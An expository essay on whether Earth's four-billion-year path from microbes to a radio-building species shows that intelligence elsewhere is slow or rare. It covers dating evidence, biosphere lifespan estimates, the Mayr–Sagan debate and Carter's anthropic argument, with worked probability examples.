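# What Earth's four billion years from simple life to technology show about intelligence elsewhere

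## Earth's timeline and the questions put to it

Earth is the only planet on which anyone has found life. It formed about 4.55 billion years ago, and microbes appeared within roughly its first billion years. A species that builds radios appeared only very recently, and the brightening Sun will probably kill off plants and animals one to two billion years from now. Since the 1980s, astronomers, statisticians and philosophers have argued over whether we can infer from this timeline that intelligence elsewhere is slow to evolve, rare, or both. The inference is difficult because we have only one timeline to study, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

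"Intelligence" here means a species able to build technology such as radio, but usage varies. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, collected the definitions in use. Brandon Carter, the physicist who opened the debate in 1983, wrote of "civilization" in one place and "intelligent observers" in another. Others have meant *Homo sapiens*, the building of radio telescopes, or any life whose technology leaves signs that astronomers could detect from afar. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, uses the word for self-aware organisms capable of statistics, geology and palaeontology, and concedes in a footnote that it is "ill-defined and loaded". The choice of definition hardly affects dating, because the first *Homo sapiens* and the first radio are about 200,000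 years apart, less than a ten-thousandth of Earth's history. It may matter more for probabilities, because people lived through nearly all of those 200,000 years without radio, and nobody knows how many species like them would ever have built one.

### The dates

Gya means "billion years ago", and Gyr means a span of a billion years. In the table below, the dates for eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals and plants), sexual reproduction and *Homo sapiens* come from *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), where Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues compiled them for their statistical model. The assessments of the oldest traces of life follow Westall's *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (2025).

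| Event | Date | Kind of evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First oceans | 4.40 Gya | Oxygen isotopes in a zircon crystal | ±0.008 Gyr on the crystal's age; the step from crystal to ocean is less secure |
| Last universal common ancestor (LUCA) | 4.2 Gya | Molecular clock | 4.09–4.33 Gya; disputed |
| Carbon of possibly biological origin, Australia | 4.1 Gya | Carbon isotopes in graphite inside a zircon | Age good to ±0.01 Gyr; biological origin contentious |
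| Possible microbial structures and chemical traces, Greenland | 3.7–3.8 Gya | Shapes in rock, isotopes | Suggestive, not definitive |
| Abundant signs of life | From about 3.5 Gya | Microfossils, microbial mats turned to stone | Little doubt |
| Oxygen accumulates in the air | 2.4–2.3 Gya | Chemistry of sediments | Small; local traces of oxygen are older |
| Eukaryotes | About 1.8 Gya | Molecular clocks | Roughly 1.6–1.9 Gya |
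| Sexual reproduction | About 1.2 Gya | Fossil red algae | A minimum age; sex may be as old as eukaryotes |
| Animals | About 0.6 Gya | Fossils, molecular clocks | Clocks tend to give older dates than fossils |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years ago | Fossils, DNA | Negligible on this scale |
| Radio | About 130 years ago | Written records | None |

The date for the oceans comes from zircon, a mineral hard enough to outlast the rock in which it grew. Wilde, Valley and colleagues (2001), in *Evidence from detrital zircons for the existence of continental crust and oceans*, dated one grain from the Jack Hills of Western Australia to 4.404 Gya. Its oxygen was richer in the heavy isotope oxygen-18 than it would have been if the grain had grown in magma straight from Earth's mantle, which suggests the magma had taken in rock altered by liquid water at low temperature. Sceptics argued that water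 might have seeped into the crystals much later, through damage from their own radioactivity. Cameron, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for Oceans pre-4300 Ma Confirmed by Preserved Igneous Compositions*, checked for that damage and found 115 grains older than 4 Gyr that were dry and nearly intact. Many of these still had the raised oxygen-18.

However, Decocq, Lichtenberg and van Westrenen (2026), in *Redox sensitivity of the surface conditions and climate state*, simulated the young Earth cooling from a molten state, and in every scenario the surface stayed too hot for an ocean to form easily by 4.4 Gya. The Moon's formation raises another doubt, because the collision that produced it melted much of Earth. Westall cites a new date of about 4.36 Gya for that collision, some 150 million years later than older estimates. If that date is right, any ocean recorded by the oldest zircon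 was destroyed, and the time available for life to emerge starts at about 4.34 Gya. The zircons are physical evidence and the simulations may lack some process, so 4.4 Gya remains a fair starting point, with an uncertainty of about a hundred million years.

Biologists get the oldest date for life from a molecular clock, without any fossil of that age. This method counts the differences between related genes and converts the count into time, using a rate calibrated against fossils of known age. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) used it to date LUCA, the organism from which all life known today descends, to about 4.2 Gya. They also estimated that LUCA had around 2,600 proteins and lived in an established ecosystem, so it was not the first living thing. If the date is right, which other researchers dispute, life must be even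 older.

The direct traces of life are weaker evidence than their precise ages make them seem. Westall points out that meteorites and processes in the crust can produce carbon with the same isotope ratio as the 4.1 Gyr-old graphite, and that heat and pressure have badly deformed the Greenland rocks. Much better evidence is unlikely, because so little rock of that age survives. According to *Pioneers of Origin of Life Studies*, only four known terrains are older than about 3 Gyr, and the Greenland one covers some 140 square kilometres. The lack of fossils from before 3.5 Gya is therefore poor evidence that life was absent. So the wait between oceans and life could have been 0.2 Gyr or less if LUCA's date is right, or up to 0.9 Gyr if we accept only the undoubted traces.

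The next steps came slowly. According to these dates, more than half of life's history passed before the first eukaryotes appeared, and two thirds of the remaining time passed before the first animals did.

### The time left

The Sun brightens as it ages because fusion makes its core denser, which speeds up fusion. It will be about 9% brighter than now in 1 billion years and about 20% brighter in 2 billion. On Earth, the weathering of silicate rocks partly offsets the warming. Volcanoes emit carbon dioxide, rain carries it down to the rocks, the rocks react with it, and the products end up as carbonate on the sea floor. Weathering is faster in a warmer climate, so a brighter Sun means less carbon dioxide in the air and a weaker greenhouse effect. Plants could eventually die from lack of carbon dioxide if weathering removes enough of it to limit the warming, or from heat if it doesn't.

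Most of the later literature relies on an estimate of how long plants can survive from Caldeira and Kasting (1992), *The life span of the biosphere revisited*. Ten years earlier, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield had estimated that plants had only 0.1 Gyr left, assuming that photosynthesis stops below 150 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Caldeira and Kasting pointed out that plants using C4 photosynthesis, such as maize and sugar cane, can live on less than 10 parts per million. They calculated that these plants would run short of carbon dioxide 0.9 Gyr from now, or that plants would have 1.5 Gyr if heat were the limit instead. Three decades later, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a range of 0.8 to 1.3 Gyr.

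Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, nearly doubled the estimated time left, to between 1.6 and 1.86 Gyr, after which the biosphere ends by overheating. Their main change was to make the weathering thermostat less responsive to temperature. Earlier models assumed that a warming of 10 to 20 degrees multiplies the weathering rate by e (about 2.7), but recent data suggest that this takes nearer 30 to 40 degrees, which leaves more carbon dioxide in the air. Plant roots also speed up weathering by filling the soil with carbon dioxide, so when plants begin to starve, weathering slows and the decline in atmospheric carbon dioxide slows or even reverses for a time. Graham and colleagues also relaxed the assumed limits of plant life, to a minimum of 2.9 parts per million of carbon dioxide and a maximum of 65 °C. The temperature limit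 is generous, since it comes from a grass in geothermal soil that withstands such heat only with the help of a virus-infected fungus on its roots. The traditional limit of 50 °C gives the 1.6 Gyr estimate. Across the full range of weathering behaviour they tested, the time left runs from about 0.5 to 1.86 Gyr.

Two later studies tested the new estimate. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added the weathering of rock on the ocean floor. Strong weathering shortens the lifespan by about 0.3 Gyr and makes starvation the cause of its end again. They also let volcanic emissions vary at random. With modest variation, fewer than 1% of their simulated futures ended before 0.8 Gyr. With the largest variation, 84% did, but at that setting emissions often nearly stopped, which is hardly realistic. They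 judge that a lifespan of more than 1 Gyr is still likely.

In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) replaced the simplified climate equations of earlier work with a three-dimensional climate model and found that the simplified equations exaggerate the warming. They modelled two extremes, a perfect thermostat and no thermostat. With a perfect thermostat, C4 plants starve at 1.35 Gyr by the old threshold of 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, though cacti and some water plants might survive until 1.84 Gyr. With no thermostat, heat kills most land plants at 1.68 Gyr and the last of them at 1.87 Gyr. The agreement with Graham and colleagues lends the results some support because the two studies used different climate models, but Haqq-Misra and Wolf took the 65 °C limit from that earlier study, and they present their lifetimes as maximums. In another three-dimensional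 model, which they discuss, the oceans begin to boil away in a runaway greenhouse after only 1.1 Gyr. Andrew Rushby, an astrobiologist at Birkbeck, University of London, called the new results "broad estimates" in Live Science's *Study suggests life on Earth has around 1.8 billion years left*.

The arguments depend on T, the length of the *habitable window*, which is the period during which a planet can support the life in question. The window is longer for microbes than for plants, perhaps by a billion years. Counting from 4.4 Gya, Earth's window for complex life is about 5.3 Gyr on the 1992 starvation estimate and about 6.3 Gyr on the longest recent estimates. Humans appeared 83% of the way through it in the first case and 70% in the second.

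### Rates, odds and missing anglers

The debate runs on a small statistical vocabulary, and a fishing lake will do to explain all of it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat each great transition in evolution as a random event that becomes possible once the previous one has happened. The same mathematics describes fish that bite at random, on average once in ten hours. The *rate* is the chance of a bite per unit of time, here one tenth per hour. The *mean waiting time*, τ, is the inverse of the rate, here ten hours, and is the average wait of an angler who could stay forever. The chance of at least one bite within a time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ), which is very nearly t/τ when t is much shorter than τ. An angler who stays for one hour has a 9.5% chance of a bite.

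An angler comes to a lake she does not know. It is either well stocked, with a mean wait of one hour for a bite, or poor, with a mean wait of ten. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each possibility before she casts, and here she thinks they are equally probable. She gets a bite within an hour. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of what happened if that hypothesis is true, which is 63% for the well-stocked lake and 9.5% for the poor one. The ratio of the two, about 6.6, is the *Bayes factor*. Multiplying her prior odds by it gives her *posterior*, the belief she should hold after the bite, which is 6.6 to 1 in favour of the well-stocked lake, or 87%. If she had known beforehand that nine in ten lakes in the area are poor, the same bite would have brought her only to 42%. Statisticians commonly call evidence "strong" when the Bayes factor passes 10, and Kipping uses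 that threshold for the origin of life.

A *selection effect* is a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave something, or someone, to be counted. Suppose the lake closes after five hours, and the clubhouse wall has photographs of anglers with their first fish, each labeled with the time the catch took. Every time on the wall would be under five hours, whether the lake was full of fish or so empty that the mean wait was a thousand hours, because anglers who caught nothing have no photograph. In the nearly empty lake, the times on the wall would average about two and a half hours, and a visitor who took that for the usual wait would be wrong by a factor of four hundred. Humanity's own history is like a single photograph on that wall, and the end of Earth's habitable window is the closing time.

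### Three questions

It is easy to slide between three questions about intelligence that have different answers.

- How long does intelligence take where it arises?
- How probable is it that intelligence arises on a suitable planet before the window closes?
- How many improbable steps lie on the way?

Earth's history bears most directly on how long intelligence takes to arise. Here it took about 4.4 Gyr from the first oceans, and on any planet where it arises, it must take less than T, the length of the planet's habitable window. Earth's history does not show the probability, which is the share of suitable planets where intelligence arises within that window. The time taken does not determine this probability. If intelligence always had to wait 4 Gyr for, say, oxygen to build up, and then followed without fail, it would arise on nearly every suitable planet with a window like Earth's. It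 could also arise quickly in the few places where it happens and be absent from a billion others.

The number of improbable steps in our past is a separate question from how improbable each one was. Graham and colleagues observe that a longer future for the biosphere implies fewer such steps, which may make intelligence more common than some authors have thought. But they add that intelligence could be extremely rare even with only one such step, because that step's probability could be arbitrarily low. Three steps with a one-in-ten chance each are together far more likely to occur than a single step with a one-in-a-billion chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their work with that of earlier authors, who assumed the steps were improbable and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fix the number at four and estimate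 the rates.

All three questions are about planets that suit life. The number of such planets is a question for astronomers, and Kipping, who has published one of the most confident cases for a rapid origin of life, says that Earth's conditions "could be incredibly rare".

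## Treating Earth as a typical case

Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, so the simplest guess is that it takes about that long elsewhere. This guess depends on Earth being a typical inhabited planet, which people who write about extraterrestrial intelligence often assume, usually in passing.

In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) explicitly assume "that the earth is typical" and take four billion years as the average time for evolution to produce a species that can communicate across space. They expect life to start quickly on any habitable planet. They also hold that evolution tends towards greater complexity, which makes intelligent beings, and later written records, "a certainty and just a matter of time".

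Their subject is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that has had ample time to produce them. They use a short form of the Drake equation, the standard recipe for estimating how many civilisations there are:

N = P × f × L / S

Here N is the number of technological civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time, P the number of Earth-like habitable planets, f the share of those planets that ever produce such a civilisation, L how long a civilisation lasts, and S how long a planet supports life. With a million planets, f equal to 1 and S equal to 5 Gyr, N equals L divided by 5,000 years. Because we have found no other civilisation, they take N to be at most 1 and conclude that civilisations typically last no more than 5,000 years. They present this as a limit under optimistic assumptions and accept that a smaller f would allow civilisations to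 last longer.

Most of the support for setting f to 1 comes from Earth. Rahvar and Rouhani admit that the four-billion-year figure looks arbitrary, since evolution depends on generation length, which may differ between planets. They conclude only that four billion years can't be ruled out as the typical time, which is true but applies equally to many other numbers.

### The reference class problem

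Anyone who calls a thing typical has to say what class it is typical of. The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every individual has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes, whose statistics may conflict. Suppose, he wrote, that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite conclusions about whether a doctor should send a consumptive Englishman there.

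Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, made this a central question about single cases. He advised using the narrowest *reference class* for which we have reliable statistics. The doctor would look for figures on consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, and the most relevant class may contain only the patient himself.

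Philosophers often treated this as a defect specific to Reichenbach's view of probability. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the main rival views also face it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. He divided the problem into two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is, and Hájek answered that every probability is conditional. On this view, there is a probability that the patient will benefit given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability that he will benefit. The second question is which of these probabilities should guide us, and Hájek thinks it remains unsolved.

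Applied to planets, Hájek's answer means that "the probability of intelligence" has no value until someone adds a condition, such as "given a rocky planet with oceans" or "given a planet with animals". It does not settle which condition to use for a planet we know little about. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can keep the problem small across a batch of predictions, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. That is useful to insurers, but astronomers have no batch of inhabited planets to make predictions about.

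### One species in fifty billion

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan disagreed about whether it is worth searching for radio signals from other civilisations, and their dispute depended mostly on the choice of class (*A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, Mayr and Sagan 1996). Mayr thought the search was hopeless. He argued that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth and only one has had the kind of intelligence that founds a civilisation. Bacteria and their relatives were the only life on Earth for two billion years and did not produce it. None of the millions of species of plants and fungi came near it, and only one of 60 to 80 early animal lineages led to it.

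His total is rough. Mayr started from 30 million living species and an average species lifetime of 100,000 years. If there had been 30 million species at every moment since life began, the total would be more than a trillion, so his 50 billion already allows for far fewer species in the past. Others have used different methods or counted something else. Stevenson and Barrs, in *Re-evaluating the probability of the emergence of intelligence using suitable terrestrial data*, estimated the number of species in two narrower groups. The table compares their figures with the others, and every row includes the same single success.

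| Class in which humans are the one success | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All species since life began | Up to 50 billion | Mayr and Sagan |
| All species since life began | About 1 billion | Rahvar and Rouhani |
| Species with complex cells, last 0.55 Gyr | At most 442 million | Stevenson and Barrs |
| Mammal species, last 65 million years | About 39,000 | Stevenson and Barrs |
| Orders of mammals | About 24 | Mayr and Sagan |
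| Planets known to have life | 1 | |

Sagan argued that if we may extrapolate from Earth, we should expect enormous numbers of Earth-like planets, each with enormous numbers of species, and at least one species on each planet should become technological well within the lifetime of its star. He added that Mayr's figure of one technological species in 50 billion is worthless if we may not extrapolate from one example, and that Mayr could not "have it both ways". Mayr replied that nobody has any evidence that other planets are stocked with species. Sagan answered that he had inferred their existence from the same data Mayr used to infer that no other civilisations exist.

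Suppose Mayr's ratio of one intelligent species in 50 billion is the true chance for each species. A planet that produces 50 billion species would then have a 63% chance of producing at least one intelligent species, so intelligence would arise on most such planets. If the chance per species were a thousand times smaller, intelligence would arise on only about one such planet in a thousand, but its inhabitants would also count one intelligent species in 50 billion. Mayr's ratio therefore fits a galaxy full of civilisations and a nearly empty one equally well. The search for signals depends on the chance per planet, which this ratio doesn't establish.

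Species are also poor substitutes for independent trials. When Mayr argued that bacteria and single-celled organisms never became intelligent, Sagan pointed out that some of them were our ancestors, so their descendants did. Most species lacked the traits needed to evolve high intelligence. *Children of time* (2023) dates nearly all the known combinations of high intelligence, social life and tool use to the past 66 million years, which would rule out most of Mayr's 50 billion species as serious candidates.

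Even the count of one success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first to succeed may stop others from doing so. When Mayr noted that only one of some 20 human civilisations developed radio, Sagan asked whether the Aztecs might have developed it in a few more centuries if Europeans had not destroyed them. Mills and colleagues discuss the possibility that the first species with human-like intelligence could likewise stop a second, closely related one. They also doubt that human intelligence differs from that of other animals as much as the usual argument requires, since crows and several other animals use tools.

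Sagan's bottom row has a worse fault than Mayr's top row. Observers exist only where intelligence has evolved, so the first planet any observer studies will give a count of one out of one, however rare intelligence is. Sagan's dilemma defeats Mayr's extrapolation but does not strengthen Sagan's own. Sagan came close to admitting this, since he did not insist that his arguments were compelling and wanted to settle the question by listening for signals.

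### Many pathways

Sagan had another reply, which does not depend on Earth being typical. In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had argued that evolution reached humans through so many unlikely steps that it would never repeat them elsewhere. Sagan agreed that humans would not evolve elsewhere, but a search for signals needs only creatures that can build and operate radio telescopes. They might live in the sea or the air and have any number of limbs. Even if each evolutionary route to such a creature is very unlikely, there may be enough routes that evolution has a reasonable chance of completing one. With a thousand independent routes, each with a one in ten thousand chance, the chance of completing at least one would be nearly 10%.

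This is a sound objection to Simpson. We can't infer how improbable intelligence is from the improbability of our own history, just as we can't infer the odds against somebody winning a lottery from the odds against a particular ticket. However, Sagan had no estimate of the number of routes to intelligence, and their combined probability could still be tiny. Mayr's long list of failures gives some support to that possibility, because Earth's other lineages had the chance to find another route and none has yet done so. Sagan thought that selection would favor intelligence, since "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr answered that most of life has done very well without brains.

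### What one waiting time is worth

Statistically, a single case can give limited support to an extrapolation, and for waiting times we can calculate how much. Both men argued as if a single case must either support the extrapolation fully or not at all.

Suppose that the arrival of intelligence is a single random event with a constant rate and an unknown mean waiting time τ. We have seen one wait, of 4 Gyr. Suppose also, for now, that we could have seen a much longer one.

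If the mean wait τ were 158 Gyr, the chance of a wait of 4 Gyr or less, 1 − e^(−4/τ), would be 2.5%, so our wait would be surprisingly short. If τ were 1.1 Gyr, the chance of a wait of 4 Gyr or more, e^(−4/τ), would be about 2.5%, so our wait would be surprisingly long. The 95% interval for τ therefore runs from about 1.1 to 158 Gyr. A Bayesian who began with a *log-uniform prior*, which gives every order of magnitude of τ the same probability, would get exactly the same interval.

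Across this range, the chance that intelligence arises in time on a planet with a habitable window of 5.3 Gyr would fall from 99% at the short end to 3% at the long end. At the long end, Rahvar and Rouhani's f would also drop from 1 to about 0.03, and their limit on the lifetime of a civilisation would rise from 5,000 years to about 160,000.

Still, even one case would make a mean wait of 1,000 Gyr very hard to believe, because a wait as short as ours would then have only a 0.4% chance. A few more cases would narrow the interval considerably. If we knew of two planets, chosen without bias, whose waits averaged 4 Gyr, the top of the interval would fall from 158 to 33 Gyr. With ten such planets, the interval would run from 2.3 to 8.3 Gyr.

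The width of the range also depends on assuming a single random event, which one case cannot test. If intelligence needed four events in a row, each with the same mean wait, Earth's 4 billion years would imply a narrower range for the mean total wait, from 1.8 to 15 billion years, because long and short waits partly cancel out. Fergus Simpson of the University of Barcelona has suggested that the slow part is the growth of species from microbes to larger sizes, which would make intelligence slow to evolve but almost inevitable. If such a process runs at roughly the same pace everywhere, 4 billion years is close to typical.

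Sagan similarly took 4.6 Gyr as the typical time from the birth of a planetary system to a technical civilisation, using what he called "the statistics of one". He imagined a curve on which the chance that a civilisation has arisen reaches about 50% by 5 Gyr and perhaps approaches 100% by 10 Gyr. A single random event with a 50% chance of happening by 5 Gyr would have only a 75% chance by 10 Gyr. Sagan's steeper curve therefore requires planets to differ less in their timing than a single random event would make them, and nothing in Earth's record supports that.

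We could only have observed a wait that fit within Earth's habitable window, which is far too short for a wait of 158 Gyr. Carter's argument starts from this fact. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left this selection effect out of their model, they found it almost certain that every transition would happen within 100 Gyr. With the effect included, the model gives no upper limit on the transition times.

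### Crows and vowels

The calculation so far assumes that other planets would, given enough time, go through the same steps as Earth. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver rejects this assumption. In a critique of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, he restates their reasoning as an experiment on crows. A researcher gives a crow a series of puzzles of unknown difficulty and times each solution. Puzzles the crow solves quickly are probably easy, so other crows should solve them too, and puzzles it solves slowly are probably hard. If Earth's habitable window is compressed into a 50-minute session, we are now 40 minutes in. The crow, which stands for Earth, solved the origin of life near the start and human-like intelligence about a second ago.

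Lineweaver accepts that one example can teach us about others of its kind. In 2002 he and Tamara Davis used the same reasoning to argue that life starts easily. But the results apply to other planets only if the same kinds of events happen there. All known life shares the origin of life. Complex cells, sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence came later, on a single branch, and none of the hundreds of other major lineages went through them. Lineweaver sees them as events specific to one lineage's history. On this view, using their dates to predict when they will happen on other planets is like using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation that began around 1400, to predict when it will happen there.

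The comparison is a good one, but it also shows where the objection is weak. Pronunciation changes in every spoken language, and a linguist who knew only English could reasonably guess that it would change in others, even though no other planet will have a Great Vowel Shift. Whether an event looks unrepeatable depends on how finely we describe it, which is Venn's problem applied to events instead of patients. The merger of two particular microbes happened once and will never happen again, but if we describe it as the appearance of cells that can build large bodies, it may have to happen in any biosphere before there can be animals or anything like them.

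Lineweaver also draws a stronger conclusion than his objection supports. He treats the fact that only one species acquired human-like intelligence as strong evidence that we should not expect it elsewhere, a view he had already presented in *Paleontological Tests* (2007). This is Mayr's argument, which uses Earth's other lineages as the reference class. If Earth's history is too peculiar for us to infer timing on other planets, it is hard to see why it should be more reliable for inferring what never happens on them.

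Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their conclusion holds only if intelligent life elsewhere needs transitions similar to Earth's, and they give two reasons to think it does. One is that some transitions may have universal features. For instance, wherever natural selection builds complex organisms out of simple ones, it probably has to join units that once lived separately and keep them from competing with each other. Universal features are plausible for the transitions to complex cells and large bodies, but less so for sexual reproduction or language, where we have no general theory of what evolution must do.

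Their other reason is that our civilisation is probably typical of civilisations. If there were a much easier route to intelligence, most civilisations would have taken it, and our own ancestors probably would have too. For example, if an easier route produced 99 civilisations for every one that took ours, a civilisation picked at random would have only a 1% chance of a history like ours.

The argument treats us as a random draw from all civilisations, which is a disputed choice of reference class. Even if we accept that choice, the argument counts only against routes much easier than ours, not against a large number of equally hard ones. If there were a thousand equally hard routes, each civilisation would find an improbable history behind it, and intelligence would still be a thousand times more common than our own route suggests. Sagan's point about pathways therefore still holds, but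 if the chance along each route is one in a trillion, a thousand routes raise the total to only about one in a billion.

### More cases from Earth

Since other planets are out of reach, Stevenson and Barrs looked for more cases among Earth's own lineages. They counted how often various traits had evolved, converted the counts into rates, and used the rates in a Bayesian model. They found 14 separate origins of warm-bloodedness and four of tool use. To represent intelligence, they chose what they call literary abstraction, meaning art, writing and mathematics, and found only one origin, in the human line.

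A rate estimated from one event depends on the starting date. Stevenson and Barrs get 1.8 events per billion years counting from the last great rise in oxygen (which they date to 0.55 Gya), 0.4 from the earlier rise (2.45 Gya), and about 0.23 from the origin of life. The implied mean waits are 0.55, 2.45 and 4.3 Gyr, which are the lengths of the three periods. There may be good biological reasons to prefer one starting point, such as the oxygen that a large brain needs, but they have to come from evidence other than the single event.

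Stevenson and Barrs's most striking result is a 98% probability, per hundred million years, that abstraction emerges once primates exist. They dismiss it because it merely confirms that *Homo erectus*, which they credit with the first art, was an ape and that we too descend from apes. They are more interested in a calculation that suggests apes appeared later than they might have. But its Bayes factor is only about 4, well below the usual threshold of 10, and it concerns apes rather than intelligence. They conclude that they cannot call intelligent life either probable or improbable.

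The preprint therefore does not enlarge the sample. Related primates share whatever their common ancestor had already acquired, which is why Stevenson and Barrs count spoken language in the apes as a single origin. A second case of technological intelligence would have to come from a species that developed it separately. A second case of a step that all animals share, such as the origin of complex cells, would have to come from outside the animal kingdom, and evidence of a second origin of life would have to come from organisms unrelated to any we know.

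## Carter's argument from our late arrival

Earth is our only example of intelligence evolving, so we can compare the four billion years it took only with how long the Sun can support life here. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, made that comparison and concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun can support life. Civilisations like ours would then be "exceedingly rare", even if planets like Earth were common.

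Nine years earlier, Carter had coined the term "anthropic principle" for the warning that we can only observe conditions that allow observers. He later regretted the name, because the warning would apply equally to extraterrestrials, and suggested "self-selection principle" instead.

Carter had a precedent from physics. In 1937 Paul Dirac noticed that the age of the universe, in natural units, roughly matches a power of the strength of gravity, and he proposed that gravity weakens over time, which would preserve the match. In 1961 Robert Dicke pointed out that creatures like us could live only around the time when the match holds, because some stars must already have burned out to supply our chemical elements while others must still be shining. This selection effect explained the coincidence without new physics. Carter thought he had found a closer coincidence with the same kind of explanation.

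### The premises

The argument compares three times. Evolution took about 4 Gyr to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth (later accounts often round this up to 5 Gyr, roughly the age of the planet). The Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 Gyr in all. The third time is the mean wait for intelligence on a planet like ours if the planet could last forever, and nobody knows it. The argument then runs as follows:

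1. The time intelligence took here matches the Sun's lifetime to within a factor of about two.
2. Biology and the Sun keep separate clocks. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.
3. Nobody understands evolution well enough to predict the mean wait, which could be far shorter or far longer than the Sun's lifetime.
4. A mean wait close to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence, and is therefore improbable in advance.
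5. If the mean wait were far shorter, we should have appeared much earlier.
6. If it were far longer, the few civilisations that appeared at all would tend to appear about as late as ours.

So the mean wait is probably far longer. Some critics reject the second premise because a planet's air and climate depend on its star, but we assume it here.

Carter supported the third premise with a rough calculation. In a large population, strong natural selection can bring about major changes within a few thousand generations. If selection had pushed steadily towards a civilisation from the start, evolution could have produced one tens of thousands of times sooner than it did, so a very short mean wait is not absurd. A very long mean wait is not absurd either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if a step needs one exact combination of elements that can each take two states, every additional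 element halves the step's rate, and a hundred would slow it by a factor of about 10^30.

Carter rejected a short average time for intelligence to evolve because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why we should have arrived so long after the expected time. Mills and colleagues have since proposed that we arrived late because Earth's surface was unfit for complex life for most of its history. Without an obstacle of this kind, a process that usually takes a hundred million years would hardly ever take four billion.

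The sixth premise introduces a selection effect. If the mean wait for observers to evolve is far longer than the Sun's lifetime, most stars like the Sun burn out first. Observers appear only on planets where evolution went unusually fast. There is no reason to expect them to appear long before their star burns out, since that would take even more luck.

In the discussion printed with the paper, William McCrea, an astronomer at the University of Sussex, told Carter that evolution almost seemed to have to "anticipate a catastrophe". Carter replied that the future cut-off played no part in our past development. If stars like the Sun never died, advanced life would eventually become far more common, but most of it would appear much later than we did. The stars' deaths prevent these later cases, leaving only the early ones.

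### One step and a closing time

We can put numbers on the argument by treating the arrival of intelligence as a single random event with a constant rate λ, so that the mean wait is 1/λ. We measure time from the first oceans. Intelligence arrived at t = 4.4 Gyr, and the habitable window closes at T = 5.3 Gyr, according to the older estimate of how long plants will survive.

For the event to happen around time t, it must first fail to happen until then, which has probability e^(−λt), and then happen, at rate λ. The probability density for arrival at t is therefore λe^(−λt). Only planets where the event happened before the window closed have observers, and a planet has probability 1 − e^(−λT) of being one of them. To get the density among those planets, we divide by that probability:

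f(t) = λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

When the rate is very low, e^(−λt) is almost 1 and 1 − e^(−λT) is almost λT. The rate then cancels, leaving 1/T, or about 0.19 per Gyr. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), David Spiegel and Edwin Turner found the same limit for the origin of life. They explained that an event so improbable will almost certainly happen only once, if at all, and is equally likely to happen at any point in the time allowed.

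| Mean wait | Planets that succeed within 5.3 Gyr | Average arrival time among them | Density at 4.4 Gyr, per Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Gyr | Over 99.99% | 0.5 Gyr | 0.0003 |
| 1 Gyr | 99.5% | 1.0 Gyr | 0.012 |
| 2 Gyr | 93% | 1.6 Gyr | 0.060 |
| 4.4 Gyr | 70% | 2.1 Gyr | 0.12 |
| 10 Gyr | 41% | 2.4 Gyr | 0.16 |
| 100 Gyr | 5% | 2.6 Gyr | 0.19 |
| A trillion Gyr | 1 in 190 billion | 2.65 Gyr | 0.19 |

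The last column gives the likelihood of each mean wait, and the ratio of two entries is a Bayes factor. The date of our arrival favours a very slow rate over a mean wait of 1 Gyr by about 15 to 1, and over a mean wait of 0.5 Gyr by about 600 to 1. This supports Carter's fifth premise, at least for a single event with a constant rate. Any theory on which intelligence typically appears within a few hundred million years of the first oceans has to explain why it took so much longer on Earth.

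These odds depend on how much time Earth has left. The longest recent estimates put T at about 6.3 Gyr, which lowers the factor against a mean of 1 Gyr from 15 to 13. With a window of about 80 Gyr, the factor would fall to 1, because arriving at 4.4 Gyr would then be early, and no more probable at a very slow rate than at the fast one. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević, 2009) reports that Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had already noted that evidence of a long future for the biosphere would undermine Carter's argument. The recent extensions are far too small to do so.

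Our date barely helps us distinguish between the slowest rates in the table. Means of 100 Gyr and a trillion Gyr give it nearly the same density, with a Bayes factor of about 1.02. If we ignored selection and used λe^(−λt) alone, our date would favour the shorter mean by about ten billion to one. Dividing by the chance of success removes this preference, because the slower rate makes observers rarer without changing when they appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues proved that the same holds for a chain of several steps. The likelihood never falls to zero, however long the mean waits are.

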